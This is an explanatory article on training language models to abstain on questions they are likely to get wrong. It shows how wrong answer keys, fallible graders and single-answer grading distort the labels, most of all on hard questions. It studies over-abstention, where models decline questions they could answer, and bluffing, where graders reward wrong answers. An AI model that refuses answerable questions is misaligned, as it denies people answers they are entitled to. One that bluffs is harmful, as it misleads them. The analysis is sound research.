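# Training language models to say "I don't know" when the labels are least reliable on the hardest questions

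## What is an honesty label, and how is a model trained to abstain?

A large language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on what tended to come next in the text it learned from. It will nearly always answer a factual question, even when its training gave it no basis for an answer. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy is to train the model further to answer the questions it tends to get right and to abstain, or reply "I don't know", on the rest.

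Each training example has an *honesty label*, which marks the model's answer to a question as right or wrong. The label determines whether training pushes the model towards answering that question or towards abstaining. The *supervisor* is the source of the labels, and may be a person, an answer key, a checking program or another model. The *student* is the model that learns from the labels.

### The recipe on one question

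The usual method for training a model to abstain comes from two papers from late 2023, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues) and *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues). One trivia question in *R-Tuning* asks what field Lee Alvin DuBridge works in, and the answer key gives "Physics". The method works as follows.

1. Put the question to the model and record its answer.
2. Have the supervisor compare that answer with the key.
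3. If the answer passes, keep the answer as the training target. If it fails (say the model wrote "Music"), throw it away and make "I don't know" the target.
4. Do the same for some thousands of questions, then fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its parameters so that each target becomes more probable after its question.

One model did answer "Music" after ordinary fine-tuning, in which the correct answer was the target for every question. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained to abstain replied to the same question that it did not know. Both models answered "Jakarta" when asked where the airline Lion Air has its headquarters.

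Replacing failed answers was originally a side experiment in R-Tuning. The main version keeps the key's answer for every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Later work took up the replacement version, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as its starting point.

Replacing the targets works, but the model can end up answering fewer questions correctly than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model got 38% right before any fine-tuning. After training with replaced targets, it answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right, so it was right on about 38% of all questions, the same share as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full answer key brought the same model to 64%. The labels may have kept the model at the level it had when the supervisor graded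 it. Zhang and colleagues themselves complain that replacement throws away correct answers the model could have learned from.

A single recorded answer is also a crude measure of what a model can do. Let the *success probability* η(x) be the chance that the model answers question x correctly. If η(x) is 0.6 and the label depends on one sampled answer, the training target will be "I don't know" 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers per question and estimated η(x) as the share that were right. In one version of their method, a question counts as known if that share reaches a cut-off of 0.1, so one right answer in ten is enough. Another version keeps all ten samples, so nine right answers and one wrong one become nine training examples with the answer and one with "I don't know".

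They tried both on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 8,000 training questions. Among test questions that the original model got wrong and the new one still did not answer correctly, the cut-off version abstained on 48% and the ten-draw version on 68%. The ten-draw version also abstained on 16% of the questions that the original had answered correctly, compared with 10% for the cut-off version.

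These labels can't be reused for a different model. A model should answer "Physics" if it learned DuBridge's biography in training and abstain if it didn't. Yang and colleagues contrast this with training a model to be harmless, where people decide whether a reply is harmful. Honesty labels depend on what the particular model can do. *KARL* (2026), a later paper on abstention training, notes that someone must therefore probe each model extensively to make its labels, which don't carry over to the next model. The answer key can be written once, but thousands of answers must be graded again for each new model, which is a large part of why the supervisor is so often a program.

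### When abstaining is the better choice

How sure should a model be before it answers? That depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model that answers question x can expect

η(x) · 1 − (1 − η(x)) · λ = (1 + λ) · η(x) − λ

points. Abstaining brings 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when the expression is above zero, which is to say when

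η(x) > t, where t = λ / (1 + λ).

The number t is the *abstention threshold*. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, λ = 1 and t = 0.5, so the model should answer any question it is more likely than not to get right. If a wrong answer loses three points, λ = 3 and t = 0.75. For a question with a success probability of 0.6, answering at λ = 1 gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should answer. At λ = 3 the average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. The questions whose success probability is close to t make up the model's *knowledge boundary*, which moves whenever the penalty for an error changes.

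This is a form of Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could refuse to classify an input. The textbook version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty c to a refusal. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example c = 0.2, for which the system should classify an input only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. The two scales agree if c = 1/(1 + λ), so c = 0.2 corresponds to λ = 4.

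Most tests of language models implicitly set λ to zero. They count right answers and score an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold is 0 and a guess is always worth making. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy there than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Stating the scoring rule in the question helps, but not enough. When Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models of late 2025 scoring rules equivalent to λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored below zero, which is what a program would score by always answering "I don't know".

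The training recipe contains a threshold too, whether or not its designers chose one. The cut-off of 0.1 in *Alignment for Honesty* is the right one only if a wrong answer costs a ninth of what a right answer earns, which is very lenient. (It is some defence that the trained model learns from its right draws, and may do better than one in ten afterwards.)

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so the scoring rule sets the threshold explicitly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for "I don't know". By the same algebra as before, abstaining scores better on average when the model's chance of being right is below (1 + r)/2. On medical exam questions with four options, a random guess scores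 −0.5 on average, so a model should have no reason to abstain at r = −0.5, and neither of their two models did. At r = 0, a threshold of 0.5, the smaller model abstained on 78% of questions and the larger on 16%. At r = 0.3, a threshold of 0.65, they abstained on 100% and 41%.

The smaller model declined every question, which need not be a malfunction. Initially, 47% of its answers were right, and a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones does best to decline everything once the threshold exceeds that figure. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

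### Two ways for a label to be wrong

All of this assumes that the supervisor grades correctly, but the supervisor can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the supervisor marks as right, and a *false rejection* is a right answer it marks as wrong.

The DuBridge question can easily produce both errors. Zhang and colleagues graded free-form answers by checking whether the first few words of the output contained the key's answer. If the model writes "He was an American physicist", the check marks it wrong because the sentence doesn't contain the string "physics", and the recipe trains the model to say "I don't know" to a question it answered correctly. If the model writes "Astrophysics", a case-insensitive check marks it correct because the word contains "physics".

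A false acceptance teaches the model to bluff. If the training recipe keeps the model's own answer as the target, as Yang and colleagues' does, the wrong answer goes into the training set. If the recipe substitutes the answer from the answer key, the model still learns to answer a question it should have declined. Under reinforcement learning, the wrong answer earns 1 point instead of losing λ. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models used as graders may occasionally make this error and score a wrong bluff as correct.

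A false rejection trains the model toward *over-abstention*, which means declining questions it would have answered correctly often enough to justify trying. This is a common complaint about abstention training. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark, tested two Trust-Align models, which learn to abstain when the retrieved documents do not state the answer. Training raised the smaller model's rate of correct abstention from 36% to 89%, but it then attempted only 44% of the questions that did have an answer. Its accuracy on those it attempted was 52%, compared with 50% before training, so it had become hardly any more selective about which questions to answer.

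Mislabelled examples are only one possible cause of such a result. The benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own memory, which Trust-Align models learn to withhold, so part of the performance loss comes from a mismatch between training and test. *KARL* attributes over-abstention to a more general cause, training models to map every question outside their knowledge directly to a stock refusal.

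A training example can be misleading even when its answer was graded correctly. An and colleagues report heavy label noise near the boundary between known and unknown questions, and they list "lucky guesses" alongside formatting failures. Marking a right answer wrong because of its format is a false rejection. A lucky guess is correctly marked right, but one draw is a poor guide to a success probability of, say, 0.2. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, separate the uncertainty a question has even under perfect labelling from what the labelling process adds, and they call only the second "noise". Drawing more answers per question reduces the error from lucky guesses but does not correct a grader that marks "physicist" wrong every time.

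### How errors spread over the questions

Two sets of labels can have the same overall error rate, say 5%, but have their errors on different kinds of questions. The theory of label noise classifies these cases by what the error rate depends on.

*Uniform noise* flips each label with the same probability. For example, a fault in a data file might flip one label in twenty at random, from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

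Under *class-conditional noise*, the rate of wrong labels depends only on the true label. For example, a strict checking program might fail 10% of right answers because of their wording and pass 1% of wrong ones, whatever the question. Because it is more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one, a student trained on its labels would lean towards abstaining.

*Instance-dependent noise* has a rate that varies with the question. String matching produces this kind of noise, because it seldom errs when the answer is a year but often does when the answer is a Russian composer whose name has five accepted spellings. Im and Grigas (2023) point out in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that such a varying rate is hard to estimate accurately. A class-conditional supervisor has only two rates, and a modest sample of carefully regraded answers would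 be enough to estimate them accurately.

*Boundary-consistent noise* is a special case of instance-dependent noise. The rate of wrong labels is highest where the true label is most uncertain, at a success probability near one half, and falls as that probability approaches zero or one. Menon and colleagues think this is reasonable when people do the labelling, because annotators should make more mistakes on intrinsically hard cases. For example, a teacher marking essay answers might misjudge almost none of the clearly good or clearly bad ones, but a third of those in between.

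Boundary-consistent noise peaks where the model's success probability is one half, which is the knowledge boundary only when λ = 1. At λ = 3, the questions that matter most have a success probability near 0.75, where the noise is near but not at its peak. The questions with the most uncertain labels also differ from the hardest ones. A question that the model gets right one time in a hundred is very hard for it, but its true label is almost certain. If a supervisor erred most on such questions, its noise would be instance-dependent but not boundary-consistent.

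Training a model to abstain is difficult because the labels may be least reliable where the choice between answering and abstaining is closest. Questions that are hard to answer are often hard to grade too, and near the limit of what the model knows, even a modest error rate can change a label from "answer" to "abstain" or the reverse. The label alone does not distinguish a question the student model got wrong from one the supervisor misgraded.

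## Are labels really worse on the hardest questions?

Labels are usually worse on the hardest questions, but some very hard questions have labels that are almost always right. A label can mislead because the answer key is wrong, the grader misjudges the answer, or the one graded answer was not typical of the model. These errors need to be measured separately because they grow with difficulty in different ways, and fixing one may not reduce another.

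### Wrong answer keys

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to lie near the limit of human knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that every question has an unambiguous, easily verified solution. But FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, later judged that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflict with published research. One likely reason, reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, is that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. HLE's makers then ran their own check and arrived at 18%. The 11-point gap between two expert audits suggests that these answer keys are hard to grade.

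*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question, its final answer and its worked solution separately, using several models' attempts as extra evidence. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they could not establish whether those were sound. The 1,143 overstates the number of wrong answer keys, since some of those questions needed only a better worked solution.

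How often reviewers could reach a verdict varied by subject. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass at once, they judged about 60% of the final answers right and 37% wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not reach a verdict on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers, so those questions currently have no reliable label.

Neither audit compares hard questions with easier ones. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to doing so. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed six physics tests at different levels and counted the questions with a defect, which could be a wrong answer key, an ambiguity or a missing assumption.

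| Test | Level | Defective questions | What the experts reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | undergraduate exercises | 18 of 100 | 22 rejected answers |
| PHYBench | up to Physics Olympiad | 13 of 100 | 56 rejected answers |
| PRISM-Physics | advanced exercises | 26 of 100 | 74 rejected answers |
| HLE, physics part | graduate and specialist | 86 of 202 | 98 rejected answers |
| CritPt | current research | 21 of 56 | all 56 questions |
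| CMT-Benchmark | condensed matter research | 30 of 50 | all 50 questions |

The defect rate is 13% to 26% on problems taken from existing exercises and exams, and 38% to 60% on problems that experts wrote specially. This supports the premise that labels are worse on the hardest questions, with some reservations. On the first four tests, the experts looked only at answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that the automatic checker had rejected, so those counts are minimums. Students have also had years to find mistakes in the old exercises but not in the new questions, so the table can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of newness. Easy material has errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

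Some of the defects are simple mistakes. One HLE physics question asks for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, but the answer key gives −√2. The algebra behind the key is correct and leads to 2 − √2, but its writer made an arithmetic error in the last line. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, and the checker marked it wrong.

Part of the problem comes from how people build hard tests. The Decoder (2024) notes that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, includes only questions that at least one GPT-4 model had answered wrongly. HLE likewise excluded questions that leading models could answer. But a model also "fails" a question when its answer is right and the key is wrong, so this filter raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose that 5% of the keys in a pool are wrong, that the model never agrees with a wrong key, and that it gets 80% of the other questions right. Keeping only the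 questions it fails keeps every wrong key and a fifth of the correct ones, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%. If the model gets 95% of the other questions right, the share rises to 51%.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found "noisy and incorrect labels" in SimpleQA, even though two independent reviewers had checked each answer. They rebuilt the test as 1,000 questions and reconciled the sources behind the answers.

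Even a small test written by leading specialists had wrong labels. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists who had worked out the answers themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several of them wrong. The physicists then rechecked their own solutions, found subtle errors and corrected them. Astra was right in every case they corrected, which brought its score to 49 of 50. Abstention training on the original key would have taught Astra to say "I don't know" to calculations that it could do but the specialists had got wrong.

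Audits of this type start from the answers a checker rejected, so they can find only false rejections. If Astra and a physicist had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check the answer.

### Wrong graders

When the answer key is correct, grading mostly means comparing two answers, and the form of the answer matters more than the difficulty of the question. In one PHYBench problem, about a rope tied around three balls, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. PHYBench's rule-based checker gave no credit, although the two are equal. Ansari and colleagues attribute 40 of the 56 rejections on PHYBench to errors of this kind. On the physics part of HLE, where a language model compares the answer with the key, they found only 4 such errors among 98 rejections, although the questions are harder.

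Gupta and Joshi also find that label errors depend on the form of the answer. Rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, so nearly all their mistakes there are false rejections.

Grading is much harder without an answer key, and here the difficulty of the question matters a great deal. The main evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 language models on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Every model answered every problem 64 times. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average share of right answers across the 15 models, then sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Each model then graded a sample of the others' answers without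 seeing the key, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Correct answers were less likely to be accepted as the problems got harder, across model families and in all three subjects. Gupta and Joshi report that 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the grader's tendency to solve the problem itself and then compare answers. In one of their cases, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them in the colour Alice gave him, so the probability that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as the grader, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

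They then used another model to look for such mistakes in thousands of GPT-4o's verdicts. Among false rejections on the hardest problems, 39.1% contained a solving mistake by the grader. More than half remain unexplained, and some of those may not be grader errors at all. Difficulty here means failure to match the answer key, so the hardest group should also contain the most wrong keys, and a grader is correct to reject an answer that matches a wrong key.

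False acceptances, by contrast, showed no clear trend with difficulty for ordinary models, though two models that reason at length before their verdict did catch more errors on easier problems. Which model had written the answer mattered much more. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one. Weak models contradict themselves or make simple arithmetic mistakes, which a grader can spot. A strong model that misses a case early on will often reason consistently from there to a wrong answer.

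Even if a grader accepts the same share of wrong answers at every difficulty level, it produces more wrong labels on hard questions because there are more wrong answers to accept. Suppose the grader catches 68% of wrong answers and rejects right ones at the rates given above. These figures may come from different graders, so this is only an illustration. Of 100 answers to questions with a success probability of 0.1, it would reject about 5 of the 10 right ones and accept about 29 of the 90 wrong ones, for a total of 34 wrong labels. Of 100 answers to questions with a success probability of 0.95, it would mislabel about 2. This grader's labels are therefore worse on hard questions, and most of the errors there are accepted wrong answers, which would teach the model to bluff. The physics audits instead found right answers marked wrong, partly because GPT-5.6-Sol is usually right and partly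 because the audits examined only rejections.

On the harder mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that graders' scores levelled off at around 0.65 even as the graders' own ability to solve problems kept rising. The score averages the rate of accepting right answers and the rate of rejecting wrong ones, so a coin toss would get 0.5. Today's best models are well ahead of these graders and would surely do better on the same problems, but the difficulty has probably moved to harder ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items and the best systems lost 8. Adding more graders helps less than one might hope because they tend to make mistakes on the same items. One estimate in the survey is that nine frontier models carry about as much information as two independent votes.

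Some of the hardest problems have no answer key. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) is a set of open questions in mathematics and physics, with four models as graders. At least one grader accepted a solution on 18 of the problems, and all four agreed on only 10.

Fewer studies have examined human graders. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, two reviewers independently classified 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed on 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether the error was in the answer key or the checker, not whether the model was wrong. In the other 22, one reviewer attributed the error to the model and the other did not. That happened on 13 of 84 HLE questions (15%) and on 9 of 112 questions from the three easier tests (8%). The higher rate on HLE fits the premise that labels are less reliable on harder questions, but the numbers are small, and every reviewer had also seen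 a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

### One answer is a small sample

Suppose now that the key is right and the grader never errs. A label can still mislead, because it describes one answer and not the success probability η(x). Take an abstention threshold t of 0.5. When η(x) is above it, a single graded answer points the wrong way with probability 1 − η(x), and when η(x) is below it, with probability η(x). Together:

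chance of a misleading label = min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

The chance that sampling produces a wrong label peaks at 50% at the knowledge boundary and falls off equally on both sides. If sampling were the only source of error, labels would be as reliable on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

The peak is lopsided under a stricter threshold. At t = 0.75, the model should abstain on a question with η(x) = 0.74, yet 74% of single answers would earn the label "answer". At η(x) = 0.76 the model should answer, and only 24% of labels would be wrong.

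Errors near the boundary are frequent but lose few points. With t = 0.5, the expected scores for answering and abstaining differ by |2η(x) − 1| points, which is 0.02 points at η(x) = 0.51. The expected loss from following a single label is this difference times the chance that the label is misleading. The loss is zero at the boundary and largest at η(x) = 0.25 and 0.75, where it is 0.125 points.

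Drawing more answers helps, but slowly. At η(x) = 0.6, a majority vote over nine graded answers gives the wrong result 27% of the time, compared with 40% for one answer and about 2% for 101 answers. At η(x) = 0.51, reducing the error to 5% would take nearly 7,000 answers.

Dropping the doubtful questions takes less work. An and colleagues describe a strict variant of R-Tuning that draws ten answers per question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The chance of keeping a question is η(x)¹⁰ + (1 − η(x))¹⁰.

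| Success probability η(x) | Misleading label from one answer (t = 0.5) | Chance that ten answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 90% |

The figures are symmetric around 0.5, so a question with η(x) = 0.1 is as likely to be kept as one with η(x) = 0.9. The kept labels are rarely wrong. Even at η(x) = 0.6, fewer than 2% of the kept questions are mislabeled because all ten answers were wrong. But the filter removes almost all questions near the boundary, including questions at η(x) = 0.75 that a model should answer.

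It also doesn't correct a bad key. If the key lists −√2 and the model answers 2 − √2 all ten times, the grader rejects all ten, and the question goes into training with a label that looks very reliable and teaches the model to abstain. Over many questions with the same η(x), sampling error averages out, and the share of answers labeled "right" comes out at η(x). A bad key or a biased grader shifts that share.

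The false rejections that Zhou and colleagues measured keep rising into the hardest quarter of problems, well past the point where a typical model succeeds half the time. Sampling error, by contrast, peaks around that point. The false rejections are therefore instance-dependent noise but not boundary-consistent noise.

### The supervisor's limit and the model's limit

A question is hard for the model when the model is unlikely to answer it correctly, and hard for the supervisor when the supervisor is likely to misjudge the answer. The argument that labels are unreliable on exactly the questions where the model must learn to abstain holds only if the same questions are hard for both.

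Labels are least reliable on the questions the model finds hardest when the supervisor grades with the same ability the model uses to answer. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to this, because the same 15 models both answered and graded. This also describes a model that grades its own answers without a key, and a human specialist in a field where producing a correct key now takes days of work.

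A question can be hard for the model and still have a reliable label if the supervisor has something the model lacks. Someone who writes a trivia question usually starts from a document that contains the answer, so a model may have almost no chance of naming Lee Alvin DuBridge's field even though the answer key is not in doubt. In other cases, the answer is hard to find but easy to check. Zhou and colleagues mention prime factorisation, where finding the factors of a large number can be extremely hard but multiplying them to check is trivial.

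Chandra and colleagues tried to design their questions to have this advantage. They asked for solutions that were "simple to verify but difficult to guess", and they turned formulas into numbers so that a program could grade the answers. This made answers easier to compare with the key, although two questions still left conventions unspecified. It could not prevent mistakes in the key itself, which can be hard to get right for a hard question even when the answers are easy to grade.

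Formal proof removes more of the risk. If a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks each step, and the result does not depend on how hard the proof was to find. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the program certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended question. In one system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

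Other questions are easy for the model but hard for the supervisor, and these may now be the larger worry for the strongest models. On four tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the rejected answers, and the experts blamed GPT-5.6-Sol for 12 of the 250 rejections. The basic training recipe would have replaced all 250 answers with "I don't know". Some of the other 238 were not right answers, because the questions had no answer. For example, one PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or timing data. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information given did not determine the answer. The answer key gave 33 nanoseconds, so the checker marked this honest reply wrong.

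As a model improves, a fixed answer key becomes a worse guide to what the model doesn't know. After removing the 86 defective questions from the physics part of HLE, Ansari and colleagues tested several models on the remaining 116. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, failed 61% of them, or about 71 questions, while GPT-5.6-Sol failed 21%, or about 25. The weaker model's genuine failures are nearly as numerous as the defective questions, but for the stronger model, the defective questions outnumber genuine failures by more than three to one.

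Most abstention training has used the kind of questions on which labels are least likely to become less reliable with difficulty. An and colleagues, for example, train on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with published answers, and use an 8-billion-parameter model to judge correctness when they test the result. On such questions, a supervisor with an answer key can be right about nearly everything the student gets wrong, and sampling probably accounts for much of the label error near the boundary. These results may not carry over to frontier science, where the answer key itself is often in doubt.

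## What do errors near the boundary do to the best abstention rule?

A student model that learned everything it could from its labels would predict exactly how often the supervisor marks its answer to each question as right. At an abstention threshold of one half, this rate is often sufficient to choose correctly between answering and abstaining. At any other threshold, the correct choice also requires knowing how often the supervisor errs.

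Most of the mathematics comes from Menon and colleagues, who studied binary labels in general. Their results apply to honesty labels if the positive label means "the answer is right".

### From success probability to graded success probability

Let ρ₁(x) be the false rejection rate on question x, and ρ₋₁(x) the false acceptance rate. An answer can earn the mark "right" by being right and passing, or by being wrong and passing anyway. Adding the two gives the *graded success probability*:

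η̄(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) · η(x) + ρ₋₁(x) · (1 − η(x)).

If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and the supervisor fails 10% of right answers and passes 20% of wrong ones, then η̄ = 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.76.

η̄ ranges from ρ₋₁, when the model is never right, to 1 − ρ₁, when it is always right. In the example, the range is 0.2 to 0.9. Its width is 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁, which Menon and colleagues assume throughout is above zero. If the two error rates add up to one, the width is zero and the labels carry no information about the model.

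Some graders come close to that. If s is the grading score that Zhou and colleagues used, the band is 2s − 1 wide. Their graders' scores levelled off at about 0.65 on harder mathematics problems, so the band there is only about 0.3 wide.

### A threshold of one half survives symmetric errors

Now let the supervisor make both errors at the same rate f(x), which may differ from question to question but stays below one half. The formula then rearranges to

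η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) · (η(x) − ½).

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so η̄ is above one half exactly when η is. The rule "answer if more likely right than wrong" therefore gives the same decisions with noisy labels as with perfect ones, however concentrated the errors are on the hardest questions.

This matters in practice because the simplest training recipe, which grades one answer per question, uses this threshold. "I don't know" is the more common target on questions where η̄ is below one half, and a fine-tuned model tends to give the more common target.

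The result assumes unlimited data, and grading errors increase the amount of data needed. At f = 0.3, a model that answers correctly with probability 0.51 is graded correct with probability 0.504. Determining with 95% confidence which side of one half this probability is on takes nearly 7,000 graded answers under perfect grading and about 42,000 with these errors, even if they are independent across answers. Menon and colleagues prove a related bound that a classifier's excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2f) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where f is the highest flip rate on any question. That factor is 2.5 at f = 0.3 and 10 at f = 0.45.

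They also tested boundary-consistent noise on programs trained to tell handwritten 6s from 7s. They kept only digits that a linear rule could separate cleanly, then flipped training labels most often near the dividing line. With 30% of the labels flipped, two training methods still classified 94% and 96% of the test digits correctly. With 45% flipped, the figures fell to 69% and 81%. These results are encouraging for a threshold of one half, but the experiment tested no other threshold, and a digit's label is far more certain than that of a question at the edge of a model's knowledge.

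### When the order of the questions survives

Even if the two error rates differ, or the threshold is not one half, the labels may still correctly rank the questions by how likely the model is to get them right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, not on its exact value. A correct ranking is therefore nearly as good as a correct rule, since one well-placed cut-off can separate the questions to answer from those to abstain on.

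Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives under boundary-consistent noise, which they define formally. Take a score s(x) that puts questions in the same order as η(x), and let both error rates depend on the question only through that score: ρ₁(x) = f₁(s(x)) and ρ₋₁(x) = f₋₁(s(x)). The noise is boundary-consistent if

- (a) whenever η(x) < η(x′), also s(x) < s(x′);
- (b) neither error rate falls as η rises towards one half, and neither rises as η goes on from one half to one;
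- (c) the difference f₁ − f₋₁ never increases as the score rises.

Condition (b) allows constant rates, so class-conditional noise is a special case. To illustrate condition (c), suppose the supervisor accepts 40% of wrong answers when η is at most one half and makes no other errors. A question with η = 0.4 then gets η̄ = 0.4 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.64, while a question with η = 0.6 keeps η̄ = 0.6, so the harder question now ranks above the easier one. False rejections confined to the hard half would not cause this reversal, because they would only lower η̄ for questions that already rank below the easier ones.

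The grading errors that Zhou and colleagues measured violate condition (b), but the ranking could still be correct. If the false acceptance rate is a constant b, the formula becomes η̄ = b + (1 − b − ρ₁) · η. When ρ₁ falls as η rises, both factors in the product grow with η, and so does η̄. Boundary consistency is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a correct ranking. This argument makes the strong assumption that the supervisor's errors track the student's own success probability.

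*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a gamma-ray astronomy paper, explains that under class-conditional noise, an optimal scoring function can be learned directly from noisy labels, and the only difficulty is finding the threshold. That difficulty is central to abstention because the threshold determines whether the model answers or says "I don't know".

### Every other threshold moves

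Setting η = t in the formula for symmetric errors shows where the threshold goes:

η(x) > t exactly when η̄(x) > t + f(x) · (1 − 2t).

This is Proposition 5 in Menon and colleagues. At t = ½ the second term is zero, and at any other threshold the right cut-off depends on f(x). When the error rates are unequal, the cut-off is (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₋₁(x)) · t + ρ₋₁(x), which generally differs from ½ even when t = ½.

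A student trained without information about the errors will apply t to η̄, because it learns from the supervisor's marks. Suppose there are three supervisors and λ = 3, so t = 0.75.

When labels are flipped symmetrically with probability 0.3, η̄ = 0.3 + 0.4η, which cannot exceed 0.7. The student therefore abstains on every question, including those it always gets right. It should have answered only when η̄ > 0.6.

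Suppose 40% of wrong answers are labelled correct and no correct answers are labelled wrong. An answer with success probability η is then labelled correct with probability η̄ = 0.4 + 0.6η, which exceeds the cut-off of 0.75 once η is above 0.58. At η = 0.6, the student answers and loses 0.6 points on average under the true scoring. The correct cut-off for η̄ is 0.85.

Gupta and Joshi report a false rejection rate of 0.49 for the hardest quarter of problems. With no false acceptances, η̄ = 0.51η, so η̄ is at most 0.51. This is below the student's cut-off, so the student always abstains. The correct cut-off for η̄ would have been about 0.38.

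The errors lower some students' scores more than others'. If the student's success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best rule at λ = 3 would earn 0.125 points per question. The student with the lenient supervisor would earn 0.069, a little over half as much, and the two students that never answer would earn nothing.

The same calculation for other thresholds shows how much the result depends on the penalty. Each entry gives the success probability above which the uncorrected student answers.

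| Supervisor's errors | Intended threshold 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips of 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | never answers |
| Symmetric flips of 0.3 | always answers | 0.50 | never answers | never answers |
| False acceptances of 0.4 | always answers | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| False rejections of 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | never answers | never answers |

Symmetric flips pull every graded probability towards one half, so a student with a high threshold abstains too often and one with a low threshold answers too often. Once the flip rate f reaches 1 − t, which equals 1/(1 + λ), the student abstains on every question. A heavier penalty for wrong answers lowers the flip rate at which this happens, and at λ = 9 it is only 10%. This is a problem because a developer would set a heavy penalty where wrong answers do the most harm.

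Low thresholds have the opposite problem. *Alignment for Honesty* counts a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers is marked correct. If the supervisor accepts 10% of wrong answers, independently each time, a question the model never gets right has a 65% chance of passing as known.

Real graders can produce either extreme. For the rule-based checkers that Gupta and Joshi describe in general science, the top of the band is at most 0.58, so a student with a threshold of 0.75 would abstain on every question. For the grader that caught 17% of a stronger model's wrong answers, the bottom of the band is 0.83, so the same student would answer every question.

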